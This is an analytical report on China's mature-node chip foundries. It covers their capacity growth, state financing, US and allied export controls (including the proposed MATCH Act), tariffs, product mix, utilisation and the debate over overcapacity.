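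Hua Hong shipped 1.911 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers in the quarter. Huali Micro accounted for 293,000 of them, equivalent to about 43,000 12-inch wafers a month. The parent group's 28nm fab in Shanghai remains outside the listed company, so Hua Hong's total is a better guide to capacity at 40nm and above than at 28nm.

Hua Hong's Fab 9A in Wuxi is in production and equipment has begun to arrive at Fab 9B, according to 中财网's *华虹宏力量价齐升超预期 12英寸扩产加速兑现* (2026), a summary of brokers' research on a financial news site. In its results, Hua Hong also reports a third 12-inch phase under construction in Wuxi, but doesn't give it a fab number. The third phase may be Fab 9B, so adding the two together could count one fab twice.

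Nexchip mostly makes display drivers and image sensors, on processes too coarse to matter much for AI chips. It has benefited from customers that Taiwanese foundries displaced. In 2023, TrendForce named Nexchip, SMIC and Hua Hong as the three companies leading China's mature-node expansion.

CanSemi is smaller but also growing quickly. *CanSemi IPO exposes strains in China's mature-node chip push* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose almost 150%, from 1.04 billion yuan in 2023 to 2.58 billion in 2025, although it was still losing money. Its capacity may have grown by less, because revenue also depends on prices and utilisation.

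China's newer power and analog lines, such as those at China Resources Microelectronics and Silan, use 12-inch wafers, while much of the industry still makes these chips on 8-inch or smaller wafers. The use of 12-inch wafers alone therefore doesn't show that a line could make dense logic.

### How companies pay for the fabs

To share the cost of a large new fab, a Chinese foundry usually sets up a subsidiary to own it, keeps a little over half of the shares and sells the rest to state investors. Hua Hong's second phase in Wuxi is typical. Shareholders were to provide $4.02 billion of the $6.7 billion budget, and lenders the rest. Hua Hong and its main operating company took 51% of the shares, a national fund took 29% and an investment company of the Wuxi city government took 20%. Hua Hong gained control of the fab for about $2.05 billion, less than a third of the budget.

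The national fund is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. The central government set it up in 2014 with 139 billion yuan. A second phase of 204 billion followed in 2019, and a third of 344 billion in 2024. State banks and local governments are among its investors. The fund also backs memory makers, toolmakers and other chip companies, so its size doesn't show how much mature fabs receive.

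City governments invest to attract industry, which helps explain why SMIC's newer fabs are spread over four cities. In Beijing, SMIC took 51% of the new fab company, and the Big Fund and a local development company took about a quarter each.

Minority owners received $223 million (34%) of SMIC's $651 million profit in the third quarter of 2026, which gives a rough idea of how much of SMIC belongs to these partners. SMIC still counts the full capacity of its majority-owned fabs as its own. At Hua Hong, minority interests rose from $2.70 billion to $4.36 billion between June and September 2026. Minority owners made a small loss that quarter, so the increase must have come from new capital or changes in ownership.

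State investors can later exchange a stake in one fab for shares in the listed parent. In its annual results, SMIC reports progress on buying out the minority owners of SMNC, a Beijing subsidiary, in a deal designed around issuing new shares. SMIC shares are much easier to sell than a stake in a single fab, so such a swap could free state money for the next project.

Chinese chipmakers also raise large sums by listing shares. Hua Hong raised 21.2 billion yuan in Shanghai in 2023, partly for the second phase of its Wuxi project. CanSemi has applied to list on ChiNext, the Shenzhen exchange's board for younger companies.

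The state supports chipmakers mainly by buying equity, and its direct grants are small by comparison. SMIC recorded $223 million of government funding in 2025, or 2.4% of revenue, and $188 million in 2024. Hua Hong booked $12 million of subsidies in the third quarter of 2026, about 1.2% of its revenue. Counting only grants would therefore greatly understate the state's role, and would also leave out any benefit from cheap land, tax relief or low-interest loans.

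SMIC's earnings now cover much of its construction. In the second and third quarters of 2026, it generated $3.7 billion in cash from operations and spent $2.9 billion on fabs and equipment. It also put $2.3 billion into associates, which are companies it partly owns but doesn't control. It hasn't named the recipients. Some of SMIC's associates are investment funds, but if others are building fabs, their capacity would not appear in SMIC's published total.

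### From groundbreaking to full output

A large fab takes at least three years to reach full output. Hua Hong broke ground on the second phase in Wuxi in June 2023 and began production there about 18 months later, in December 2024. Filling the building with equipment takes longer than constructing it. Hua Hong's total capacity rose by another 43,000 8-inch equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, and the brokers expect its 12-inch lines to keep ramping up. If the second phase contributed to that rise, it was still adding capacity 39 months after groundbreaking. SMIC's schedule may be even longer, since its four sites remain short of their combined target four to six years after the company announced them.

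Part of the delay comes from equipment. Piotech, which makes machines that deposit thin films, typically delivers three to six months after an order, according to *半导体设备企业三季报* (张, 2026), a survey of Chinese toolmakers' results for the business news outlet Yicai. Customers then need three months to two years to install a machine, tune it and confirm that it works in their process. Another toolmaker, AMEC, had orders in mid-2026 that would take until the first half of 2027 to deliver.

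Customers also need time, since a new chip design takes nearly a year to go from final drawings to mass production, according to TrendForce. A company that decided in late 2026 to build a fab on an empty site would therefore add little before 2028 and probably not reach full output until about 2030. Adding machines to an existing clean room is much quicker, so most of the growth in the next two years will come from today's sites.

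### How earlier forecasts turned out

SEMI (2023) expected China's 12-inch fabs to reach 2.4 million wafers a month across all chip types in 2026, raising China's share of the world total by three percentage points from 2022. SEMI sells its current count to subscribers, but older public figures allow a rough check.

The OECD's figures imply that China's 12-inch capacity had very likely passed 2.4 million wafers a month by September 2025. The OECD's chart shows total Chinese capacity of 12 to 13 million 8-inch equivalents a month at that time. China's 8-inch fabs account for about 1.7 million of this, if they still have the 22% of world 8-inch capacity that SEMI reported for 2023. If 12-inch capacity were only 2.4 million wafers, it would account for another 5.4 million. The remaining 5 to 6 million would have to come from fabs using 6-inch and smaller wafers. That is about as much small-wafer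 capacity as the whole world has, and China is very unlikely to own nearly all of it.

The forecast may have been about right by SEMI's figures. SEMI put all Chinese capacity at only 8.6 million 8-inch equivalents in 2024, and a year or so of growth can't explain the gap between that and the OECD's figure. The OECD may include fabs that SEMI missed or left out. Either way, there is no sign that China fell short.

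TrendForce forecast that China's share of mature foundry capacity would rise from 29% in 2023 to 33% in 2027, while Taiwan's would fall to 42%. If Chinese foundries account for 70% of all growth, as TrendForce now reports for 12-inch lines, world mature foundry capacity would need to grow by only 11% over those four years for China to reach 33%. TrendForce expected growth of 6% in 2025 alone. If capacity grew at that rate in all four years, China's share would reach about 37% in 2027.

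This calculation is crude because it applies a 12-inch figure from 2026 to the whole period and to both wafer sizes, but it suggests that 33% was too low. SEMI's figure of 37% for 22nm to 40nm processes in 2026 also suggests this, although it covers a narrower range of nodes.

An older TrendForce forecast, reported in TelecomLead's *Chinese foundries to grow share in 12-inch wafer production capacity*, was more cautious. It expected Chinese foundries' share of 12-inch capacity to rise from 24% in 2022 to about 26% in 2026, and said it could reach 28% if governments approved exports of equipment for 40nm and 28nm processes. TrendForce's *China and US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* put China's share of foundry capacity at 26% by the end of 2023. That figure covers all wafer sizes, so it doesn't disprove the 12-inch forecast, but it makes a share of only 26% in 2026 look doubtful.

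Forecasts for individual fabs can prove too high when projects are cancelled or delayed, but these three forecasts for China as a whole appear to have been about right or too low.

### Plans to 2030

Public plans and national forecasts give little detail after about 2028. SMIC has not published a capacity target for 2030, and its management says only that customer demand will guide expansion. Hua Hong has not given a capacity for its third phase in Wuxi. SEMI's forecast of China's share of 22nm to 40nm capacity stops at 2028, and Yole Group's 2031 forecast combines foundries at all nodes.

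SMIC and Hua Hong together added capacity for 187,000 wafers a month (8-inch equivalent) in the year to the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, they would add roughly another 0.8 million a month by the end of 2030, about as much as the mature-logic capacity that the OECD listed as upcoming in China. Nexchip, CanSemi and others would add to that, but any capacity SMIC added in finer processes would not count as mature.

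World 12-inch capacity is also growing, which limits how fast China's share can rise. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) projects growth of 7% in 2026 and about 8% a year from 2027 to 2029. That would raise the total from 9.7 million wafers a month in 2026 to around 12.2 million in 2029. Much of the investment is in memory and advanced logic for AI, so China could gain share in mature nodes while its share of all capacity stays flat.

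Forecasts of equipment spending have risen quickly. In October 2025, Evertiq (2025) reported SEMI's estimate that chipmakers would spend $374 billion on equipment for 12-inch wafers from 2026 to 2028, with China the largest buyer. SEMI's estimates for the same three years added up to $439 billion in April 2026 (SEMI, 2026) and about $515 billion in its third-quarter edition. SEMI now expects spending to fall 6% in 2030 and grow 9% in 2031.

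Chinese toolmakers' orders are a more immediate sign. ACM Research's Shanghai subsidiary had 17.1 billion yuan of orders in late September 2026, up 88% from a year earlier. Zhang's survey attributes the growth in orders largely to AI, so not all of them are for mature capacity. China's fabs are also deliberately buying more domestic equipment, which would make expansion to 2030 less dependent on foreign export licences.

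## Which export controls reach these fabs, and which do not?

A Chinese fab that makes only 28nm or older chips can buy most American chipmaking tools without a licence, unless the US government has blacklisted its owner. Its main foreign constraint is the Dutch licence that ASML needs to ship its better immersion scanners to China. A bill before the US Congress would end sales of all immersion scanners to China, including those used for mature chips.

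### The line between mature and advanced

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, restricted China's access to AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. BIS cited military modernisation and human rights abuses. Its *Definitions of Terms* gives the thresholds in force in August 2026, under which a chip counts as advanced if it meets any one of the tests for its type.

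| Chip type | October 2022 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Non-planar transistors, or a 16/14nm or finer process | Same |
| NAND | 128 layers or more | Same |
| DRAM | Half-pitch of 18nm or less | Cell area below 0.0026 square micrometres, density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 vertical connections through the chip |

A 28nm logic line meets neither of the export rules' tests for advanced logic, because its transistors are planar and its node is coarser than 16/14nm. A planar 22nm process also meets neither test, but Intel's 22nm process counts as advanced because it uses FinFETs.

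American subsidy law uses a different threshold from the export controls. *Legacy semiconductor*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines legacy logic as planar chips of the 28nm generation or older. A planar 22nm chip is therefore neither "legacy" under the subsidy rules nor "advanced" under the export controls.

BIS hasn't changed the logic threshold in four years, but it has changed the DRAM threshold twice. In December 2024 it replaced the 18nm half-pitch with a cell area of 0.0019 square micrometres and a density of 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, according to BIS's *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*. Those numbers came from an industry roadmap's theoretical model, and real 18nm memory turned out to be less dense. BIS (2025) therefore adopted the present figures a month later, which brought more DRAM fabs under the controls.

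BIS could redefine advanced logic in the same way, but that would conflict with its stated aim. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the controls as calibrated to affect advanced production "without significantly impacting global commercial supply chains". A threshold that included 28nm would affect suppliers of cars, appliances and industrial equipment worldwide.

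### Controls on the fab

The broadest US restriction depends on what a fab makes. Under BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, a seller needs a licence to supply a Chinese facility that produces advanced chips. The requirement covers every item under US jurisdiction, including ordinary tools and spare parts, if the seller knows the facility will use it to develop or produce chips.

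The rule applies to whole facilities, not individual production lines, so a 28nm line in the same building as a 14nm line faces the same restriction. If a mature fab is physically connected to a building that makes advanced computing chips, BIS treats the two as one facility unless the exporter obtains an official opinion to the contrary.

This restriction doesn't cover a separate 28nm building. But a seller who doesn't know whether the building produces advanced chips still needs a licence to supply it with chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology. A mature fab therefore has a strong reason to show suppliers what it produces.

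BIS normally refuses licences for Chinese-owned advanced fabs but normally grants them for advanced fabs whose owners are headquartered in the United States or a listed partner country. TSMC's Nanjing site, for example, is foreign-owned and makes both 16nm and 28nm chips. If a foreign product does the same job and needs no US licence, BIS decides case by case.

US citizens and companies also need permission to support advanced chip production in China, even if they supply no American goods. This restriction matters most for maintenance, which depends on engineers as well as parts. It doesn't cover work at a fab that makes only mature logic.

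### Controls on named companies

The Entity List names companies that need a licence to receive American goods, whatever they plan to make. The Commerce Department added SMIC in December 2020. A listed company's 28nm line can therefore face restrictions that an identical line at an unlisted company does not.

In December 2024 BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List and changed 14 existing entries, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. BIS gave 16 of the listed entities a designation, Footnote 5, that extends US jurisdiction to many tools made abroad. A foreign tool can come under the rule if its maker used American technology or if it contains a chip made with such technology. In January 2025 BIS extended the same treatment to unlisted Chinese facilities that make advanced logic or DRAM.

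The rule requires no US licence for foreign-made tools shipped from Japan, the Netherlands, Germany or about 30 other allied countries, unless the exporter is Chinese-owned. ASML's shipments from the Netherlands therefore depend on Dutch decisions, even when the customer is a designated Chinese company. South Korea and Taiwan are not on the exempt list.

In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but that November it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China. SMIC usually holds 51% of its newer fab companies, so the change would cover them even if the list doesn't name them.

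### Controls on the machine

BIS also restricts tools by their technical capabilities. Tools in the strictest category, 3B001, need a licence for any buyer in China. They include the most precise immersion scanners and some etching and deposition tools. Category 3B993 covers equipment that BIS released from the strictest controls, according to Blank Rome (2024). Foreign-made tools in 3B993 need a licence only if they are going to a designated company or an advanced fab, and BIS exempts shipments from the allied countries. Ordinary production tools fall into category 3B991, and ordinary inspection tools into 3B992.

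The rules classify scanners by resolution and overlay, which is how accurately a scanner places one pattern on top of another. Overlay is critical in multi-patterning. In the eCFR, 3B993 covers scanners that can print features of 45nm or less and have an overlay error above 1.50nm but no more than 2.40nm. More precise scanners fall under 3B001.

An early version of the resolution test, in the October 2022 rules, had a 45nm limit but did not cover immersion scanners that could print 38nm features. In 2023 the anonymous lithography specialist Lithos Graphien explained in *Litho World & Commerce* that the rules set k, the process factor in the resolution formula, at 0.35, which gave an immersion scanner with an aperture of 1.35 an official resolution of 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 50nm.

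BIS later reduced k to 0.25, so 193nm scanners with a numerical aperture of about 1.07 or more now meet the resolution test. Dry scanners still don't meet it. Whether the rule covers an immersion scanner therefore depends on the overlay limit. In Lithos Graphien's interpretation, the 2.40nm limit covers ASML's widely used 1980Di but not the older 1965Ci.

A fab can't freely buy an uncontrolled scanner and upgrade it, because in January 2025 BIS added parts, software and technology that improve the resolution or overlay of immersion scanners to its export controls. The rules also cover parts that raise the output of a controlled scanner by more than 1%.

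The limits on etchers are similarly specific. A dry etcher belongs in 3B001 only if it combines a pulsed power source, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements. Many of the restricted deposition tools apply cobalt, ruthenium or molybdenum, which a standard 28nm process with copper wiring doesn't need.

The US restricts China's toolmakers more tightly than it restricts the country's mature fabs. A toolmaker in China needs a US licence to receive any item on the American control list if it will use the item to develop or produce chipmaking equipment, including ordinary 3B991 equipment. An unlisted 28nm fab can therefore import a complete American etcher more easily than a Chinese toolmaker can import controlled American parts to build one. BIS strengthened this restriction in April 2024 to hinder China's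 domestic production of tools. Temporary exceptions apply when American or allied companies direct the work.

### Dutch and Japanese licences

The Netherlands has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which print the finest patterns, out of China since 2019. In June 2023 it began requiring licences for immersion scanners with an overlay error of 1.5nm or less. It extended the requirement to the 1970i and 1980i models in September 2024, taking over that licensing decision from the US government. In April 2025 it added more measuring and inspection equipment to its controls.

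These controls require licences rather than banning all immersion scanners. *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that ASML needs permission only for its more advanced immersion models. Chinese customers provided about a fifth of ASML's sales in 2026, but that figure includes dry scanners and services, so it doesn't show how many immersion machines reached 28nm fabs.

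According to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, Japan has controlled exports of 23 categories of advanced chipmaking equipment since July 2023, including lithography, etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection tools. Allied controls therefore cover most stages of production, though each government sets its own thresholds and makes its own licensing decisions.

### What a 28nm fab could order in late 2026

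Suppose a Chinese-owned commercial fab orders a scanner, an etcher and a service contract in December 2026. Neither the fab nor any company that owns at least half of it is on the Entity List, and the fab's suppliers know what it makes. The table compares a fab in its own building with a 28nm line that shares a building with FinFET production.

| Order | Separate 28nm fab | Line sharing a building with FinFET production |
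|---|---|---|
| ASML 1965Ci scanner from the Netherlands | No US or Dutch licence on technical grounds | No US licence |
| ASML 1980i scanner from the Netherlands | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |
| Ordinary American etcher (3B991) | No licence | US licence, normally refused |
| Advanced American etcher (3B001) | US licence | US licence, normally refused |
| American service contract for the ordinary etcher | No licence | US licence, normally refused |

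The separate fab could install an ordinary American etcher and have American engineers maintain it, but it would need Dutch approval for a newer immersion scanner. It might not need that scanner, because 28nm production doesn't require the overlay accuracy that finer processes do. If the same line moved into a building that makes FinFET chips, it would lose access to both the etcher and the American engineers.

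If the US put the owner on the Entity List, even the separate fab would need a US licence for the ordinary etcher and its American parts. Shipment of the scanner would still depend on the Netherlands, because of the exemption for allied shipments.

### The bill to ban immersion scanners

The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in April 2026, would remove much of this distinction between mature and advanced fabs. The original bill would prohibit sales to China of immersion scanners and cryogenic etchers, which etch at very low temperatures, for making both advanced and "legacy chips", according to the Office of Representative Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*.

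The original text would also restrict all fabs run by SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Including Hua Hong would extend the restrictions much further into mature production than existing fab controls do, because most of its processes are at 40nm and above. Restrictions on all its fabs could affect ordinary etchers and deposition tools as well as scanners.

Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. If they didn't, Washington would extend its own jurisdiction to their companies' tools. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that writing the controls into law would also prevent a future president from lifting them without Congress.

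Lawmakers later narrowed the bill, but the version described in Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* still includes the countrywide restriction on immersion scanners. According to *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), the Senate had attached the proposal to its annual defence bill by November 2026, and the Senate text would also stop servicing of immersion scanners.

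The bill was not yet law in early December. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that, according to Senator Ruben Gallego, it needed changes and might be left out of the defence bill, which could delay it until 2027. The Dutch trade minister planned talks in Washington that week to try to stop the export-control bill.

A sales ban would mainly limit growth at 40nm and finer, where processes depend on immersion lithography. SMIC's four newer sites are still short of their combined target and would be vulnerable wherever they need more scanners. Lines at 65nm and above could largely avoid the ban by using dry machines. Existing 28nm lines could keep running, but a ban on servicing would put their output at risk over time as machines wore out or lost accuracy.

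### What Chinese toolmakers can supply

China's ability to equip a 28nm line varies greatly by production step and is weakest in lithography. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), who is one of the bill's sponsors, describes immersion scanners as equipment China cannot produce itself. Press reports in September 2025 said SMIC was testing a 28nm-class immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. A test machine still has to run reliably for months and match the overlay of other scanners before a fab can build a production line around it.

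Chinese companies are much stronger in etching. AMEC and Naura, two of the country's largest toolmakers, sell etchers to domestic fabs. Naura and Piotech also supply several kinds of thin-film deposition tools. These companies compete with American and Japanese suppliers, but a 28nm process uses many different etching and deposition steps, and a fab that can use Chinese tools for some of them may still need imported tools for others.

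Chinese toolmakers are further along in cleaning. Analysts estimated at the end of 2025 that they met about half of domestic demand for cleaning and resist-removal equipment. That share covers the whole market, including older lines that are easier to equip, so it may overstate the share at 28nm. Imported inspection and measurement tools are harder to replace, and the American company KLA has long led that market.

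Journalists reported in December 2025, citing people familiar with the policy, that Chinese authorities required chipmakers to use at least 50% domestic equipment when adding capacity. The government had not published the rule, and officials reportedly allowed exceptions when Chinese tools were unavailable.

A fab could meet the 50% target for domestic equipment while importing every scanner, because lithography typically accounts for only a fifth to a quarter of an equipment budget. A high domestic share of spending is therefore weak evidence that China could build a 28nm line without imports. Progress in domestic lithography is a better indicator than the average across all tools.

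### The dispute over extending the controls

Supporters of tighter controls argue that a mature fab's scanner can also help make advanced chips. Lithos Graphien described how a fab could use the 1980Di for 7nm production by running wafers more slowly, measuring them more often and keeping critical layers on one machine. A licence for a 28nm fab therefore relies on the buyer keeping the scanner there and using it as promised. Ricketts's office adds that Chinese companies can avoid restrictions through subsidiaries and front companies, and that allied firms can provide equipment and services that American firms can't.

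The other reason for going further is that, as China's share of mature capacity grows, customers elsewhere may come to rely on Chinese suppliers for chips they cannot easily replace. An immersion ban would slow expansion at 28nm and 40nm but have little effect on older power and analog chips, which account for much of China's mature capacity.

ASML says a ban would backfire by speeding up the development of Chinese tools, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML also has a direct commercial interest, since as much as $9 billion of its sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Lost sales could leave ASML with less to spend on research and give Chinese competitors customers who previously preferred ASML's machines.

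There is some evidence that controls encourage China to develop substitutes. BIS reported in 2024 that China had responded to them by funding research, toolmakers and additional fabs. But China was pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls and already pushes fabs to buy domestic equipment. Continued access to ASML scanners would therefore not end that effort, although it reduces the commercial pressure on fabs to buy inferior Chinese ones.

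@lithos_graphein estimates that about 350 advanced scanners are in operation and asks what would happen if ASML had to stop servicing them. Ending support could reduce existing output sooner than a sales ban, but it would also push Chinese engineers to learn to maintain and modify the machines themselves. How quickly they could do so is a large uncertainty in any forecast of the bill's effects.

European governments also object to the bill's method. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise", and EU Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič expressed serious concerns, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), an article in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online. The Dutch government wants to make its own decisions about exports, so it would object even if everyone agreed that immersion scanners posed a security risk.

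### Tariffs and other trade measures

Trade measures can reduce sales of Chinese chips but don't restrict a fab's access to equipment. The main American measure began as an investigation that the Biden administration opened under Section 301, which allows the United States to respond to unfair foreign trade practices. The investigation covered China's mature chips, including those inside other products, and silicon carbide materials, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors*.

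On 23 December 2025 the US Trade Representative (USTR) found that China's policies burdened American commerce. The resulting tariff started at 0% and will rise on 23 June 2027 (USTR, *Notice of Action*, 2025). The government must announce the new rate at least 30 days beforehand. China's embassy in Washington opposed the tariff (Zawya, *US delays announcement of China chip tariffs until 2027*).

The future tariff will be added to an existing 50% duty on Chinese semiconductors. The new tariff covers 18 product categories, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026). Because these categories cover chips and materials, a Chinese chip imported into the United States inside a washing machine would avoid the new tariff. This limits the tariff's effect on mature fabs, whose chips often reach foreign customers inside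 finished goods.

JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?* argues that leaving the tariff rate open gives President Trump leverage in trade talks. It also notes a separate 25% tariff on certain semiconductors, imposed in January 2026 under a national-security law. That tariff did not initially cover finished products containing chips.

European measures have focused more on dependence and supply. In 2024 the European Commission surveyed companies about their use of mature chips from China. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips, and China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese plant. The dispute disrupted carmakers before the Dutch government suspended its order in November. Neither the survey nor the Dutch order limited the tools that fabs in China could buy.

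## What do these fabs make now, and is any capacity spare?

China's two largest foundries have almost no spare capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC ran at 97.3% of its estimated capacity and Hua Hong at 102.9%. Switching their lines to AI chips would therefore mean making fewer other chips, such as microcontrollers for cars or the chips that supply power to AI processors. Mature fabs had more spare capacity between 2023 and 2025, and could again.

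### Products and the lines that make them

Many mature lines have extra process steps for one family of products. The table gives typical processes, to which there are many exceptions.

| Product | Use | Typical process | What the line needs beyond ordinary logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power devices | Switching large currents in cars and power supplies | 180nm and above | Transistors that withstand high voltages and currents |
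| Power-management chips | Supplying the right voltage to each part of a device | 180nm to 90nm, some at 55nm | Analog, logic and power transistors on one chip |
| Display drivers | Controlling the pixels of a screen | 150nm to 28nm | High-voltage transistors |
| Image sensors | Turning light into data in cameras | 90nm to 40nm | Light-sensitive pixels |
| Radio chips | Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile signals | 90nm to 45nm | Components tuned for high frequencies |
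| Microcontrollers | Running one task, such as controlling a motor | 45nm to 22nm, many older | Built-in flash memory |
| Specialty memory | Storing a device's start-up code | 65nm to 45nm | Memory cells that keep data without power |

The usual process for power-management chips is BCD, named after the three kinds of transistor it combines (bipolar, CMOS and DMOS). A single foundry may run several of these processes. GF Securities, which sponsored CanSemi's share listing in October 2026, names six at CanSemi in its listing recommendation, including BCD and processes for display drivers, image sensors and silicon photonics, which carries data as light.

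Production lines are specialised, so total capacity is a poor guide to whether customers can get a particular chip. *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this point about foundries, which often set up a fab for one client's product. In 2026, for example, SMIC had too few orders for phone chips and too many for power chips at the same time.

### Who buys SMIC's wafers

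SMIC reports its wafer revenue by the kind of product that the chips go into. 凤凰网 gives the following shares.

| End market | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 43.4% | 40.6% |
| Industrial and automotive | 11.9% | 19.3% |
| Computers and tablets | 15.2% | 18.3% |
| Smartphones | 21.5% | 14.3% |
| Connected devices and wearables | 8.0% | 7.5% |

SMIC's total revenue grew by 34% over the year. Industrial and automotive revenue more than doubled, to about $590 million, while smartphone revenue fell by about 10% to $440 million.

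These shares don't show which chips SMIC makes, and they include its FinFET wafers, which sell for more than mature ones. SMIC also has no separate category for data centres, so chips for AI servers must be spread among the others. These server chips are an important part of SMIC's growth. According to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said revenue beat the company's forecast because customers wanted more AI-related BCD, specialty memory and controller chips than it had expected.

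Hua Hong relies more on specialty processes. Hua Hong Grace Semiconductor reports that demand is growing for microcontrollers, flash memory, power-management chips and power devices, and that supply of some of these is tight despite its expansion.

### The case that China has built too much

"Overcapacity" can mean that machines stand idle, or that subsidies paid for fabs that could never have covered their costs. A fab running at full output can still count as overcapacity in the second sense.

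China's mature-node capacity grew more than four times as fast as global demand from 2015 to 2023, according to the most quoted source, *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The figures appear to come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which estimates that Chinese capacity grew 12.1% a year and world demand 2.9%.

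That comparison exaggerates the surplus, because a country can outgrow world demand by taking market share from others. World capacity is a better measure. It grew by 42% over those eight years, according to SIA, while demand growing at 2.9% a year would have risen by 26%. Capacity therefore outgrew demand by only about 13%. The period also ends in 2023, a weak year for chip sales, so demand growth looks slower than it was over the whole cycle.

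The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report, *Chained to China* (2025), says that Chinese makers of mature chips showed no signs of having much unused capacity. It still predicts large excess capacity "in the near future", because China accounted for 55% of the world's planned investment in new mature capacity in 2024.

CanSemi is the clearest example of a fab that is full but unprofitable. It ran at 96% of capacity in 2025 (屈, 2026, *“广州第一芯”上市！粤芯大涨275%*). It sold 12-inch wafers for an average of 4,260 yuan (about $640), less than 40% of SMIC's price for mature 12-inch wafers. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was −58%, so each wafer cost roughly 6,700 yuan to make.

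CanSemi's margin was −115% in 2023 and −71% in 2024, and has improved since (张, 2026, *粤芯半导体过会，持续亏损下拟募资高达75亿元*). The company still lost 2.35 billion yuan in 2025, after receiving 413 million in government subsidies. It expects to break even in 2029 at the earliest, assuming further subsidies.

CanSemi has good reason to keep the fab running anyway. Much of its cost is depreciation on buildings and machines it has already bought. In the first nine months of 2026 it lost 1.4 billion yuan, but its operations brought in 1.45 billion in cash, about half of it from tax refunds, according to *粤芯半导体上市后发布首份定期报告* (陈, 2026). Shutting down would save little and lose that cash. High utilisation is therefore weak evidence that a fab was worth building.

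The largest foundries are doing much better than CanSemi, whose losses don't represent the whole industry. SMIC's gross margin was 29.9% in the third quarter of 2026, and Hua Hong's was 24.6%.

### The case that China will use its own chips

*Chinese Mature Node Overcapacity* (Ebrahimi, 2024), a memo for the French institute Ifri, argues that Chinese customers will absorb most of the new supply. Ebrahimi used SMIC to represent the industry and found that Chinese customers' share of its sales rose from 47% in 2017 to 80% in 2023. He expected demand from China's makers of cars, phones and connected devices to keep growing. According to an unpublished industry study he cited, China's fabs could meet about 90% of domestic demand by 2030, up from 37% in 2020. China would then still need imports even if every announced fab were built.

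Ebrahimi predicted that the damage to Western chipmakers would be indirect. As Chinese buyers switched to local suppliers, Western companies would have to sell their chips elsewhere, pushing down prices outside China. According to the commission, Chinese customers provided 19% of Texas Instruments' revenue and 25% of onsemi's in 2024.

One doubtful part of his argument is that 17 Chinese chipmakers were putting research ahead of expansion. He based this on his calculation that they spent only 8% of their 2023 revenue on fabs and equipment. SIA's figure for Chinese foundries is 112%. The 8% also looks far too low against company accounts for 2026. Capital spending was 47% of revenue at SMIC in the second and third quarters, 61% at Hua Hong in the third quarter, and nearly 300% at CanSemi over nine months.

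Whether China has spare foundry capacity also depends on which demand is counted. Dataquest's *Semiconductor industry 2025* reports that China's foundry capacity could meet 112% of the demand from electronics sold in China, but only 71% of the demand from electronics assembled there. The second figure is lower because Chinese factories also put chips into goods for export.

### How full the fabs are in 2026

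Utilisation can exceed 100% because capacity is an estimate that assumes a certain product mix and amount of downtime. If a fab bases its estimate on wafers with 30 printed layers and its actual orders average 29, it can process about 3% more wafers than planned. Shorter maintenance stops have the same effect.

Hua Hong's utilisation fell from 108.7% to 102.9% over the year because its capacity grew faster than its shipments. SMIC's rose from 95.8% to 97.3% (文, 2026, *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*). SMIC expects utilisation to fall slightly in the fourth quarter as it opens new capacity and runs more engineering and research wafers.

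Utilisation of older 8-inch lines has risen too. It averaged around 80% at the ten largest foundries in 2025, according to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007. *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (Global Times, 2026) reports that it reached 88% in the first half of 2026 and that TrendForce expected 90% in the second half.

Utilisation was much lower in the previous few years. SMIC's was still only 90.4% in the third quarter of 2024, after rising 5.2 percentage points, according to The Standard's *SMIC net jumps 58pc on record revenue*. Hutcheson's undated note *China's IC Market Flooding* put world utilisation for mature chips at "well below 80%" and described price collapses in China. That description no longer fits the foundries that publish figures.

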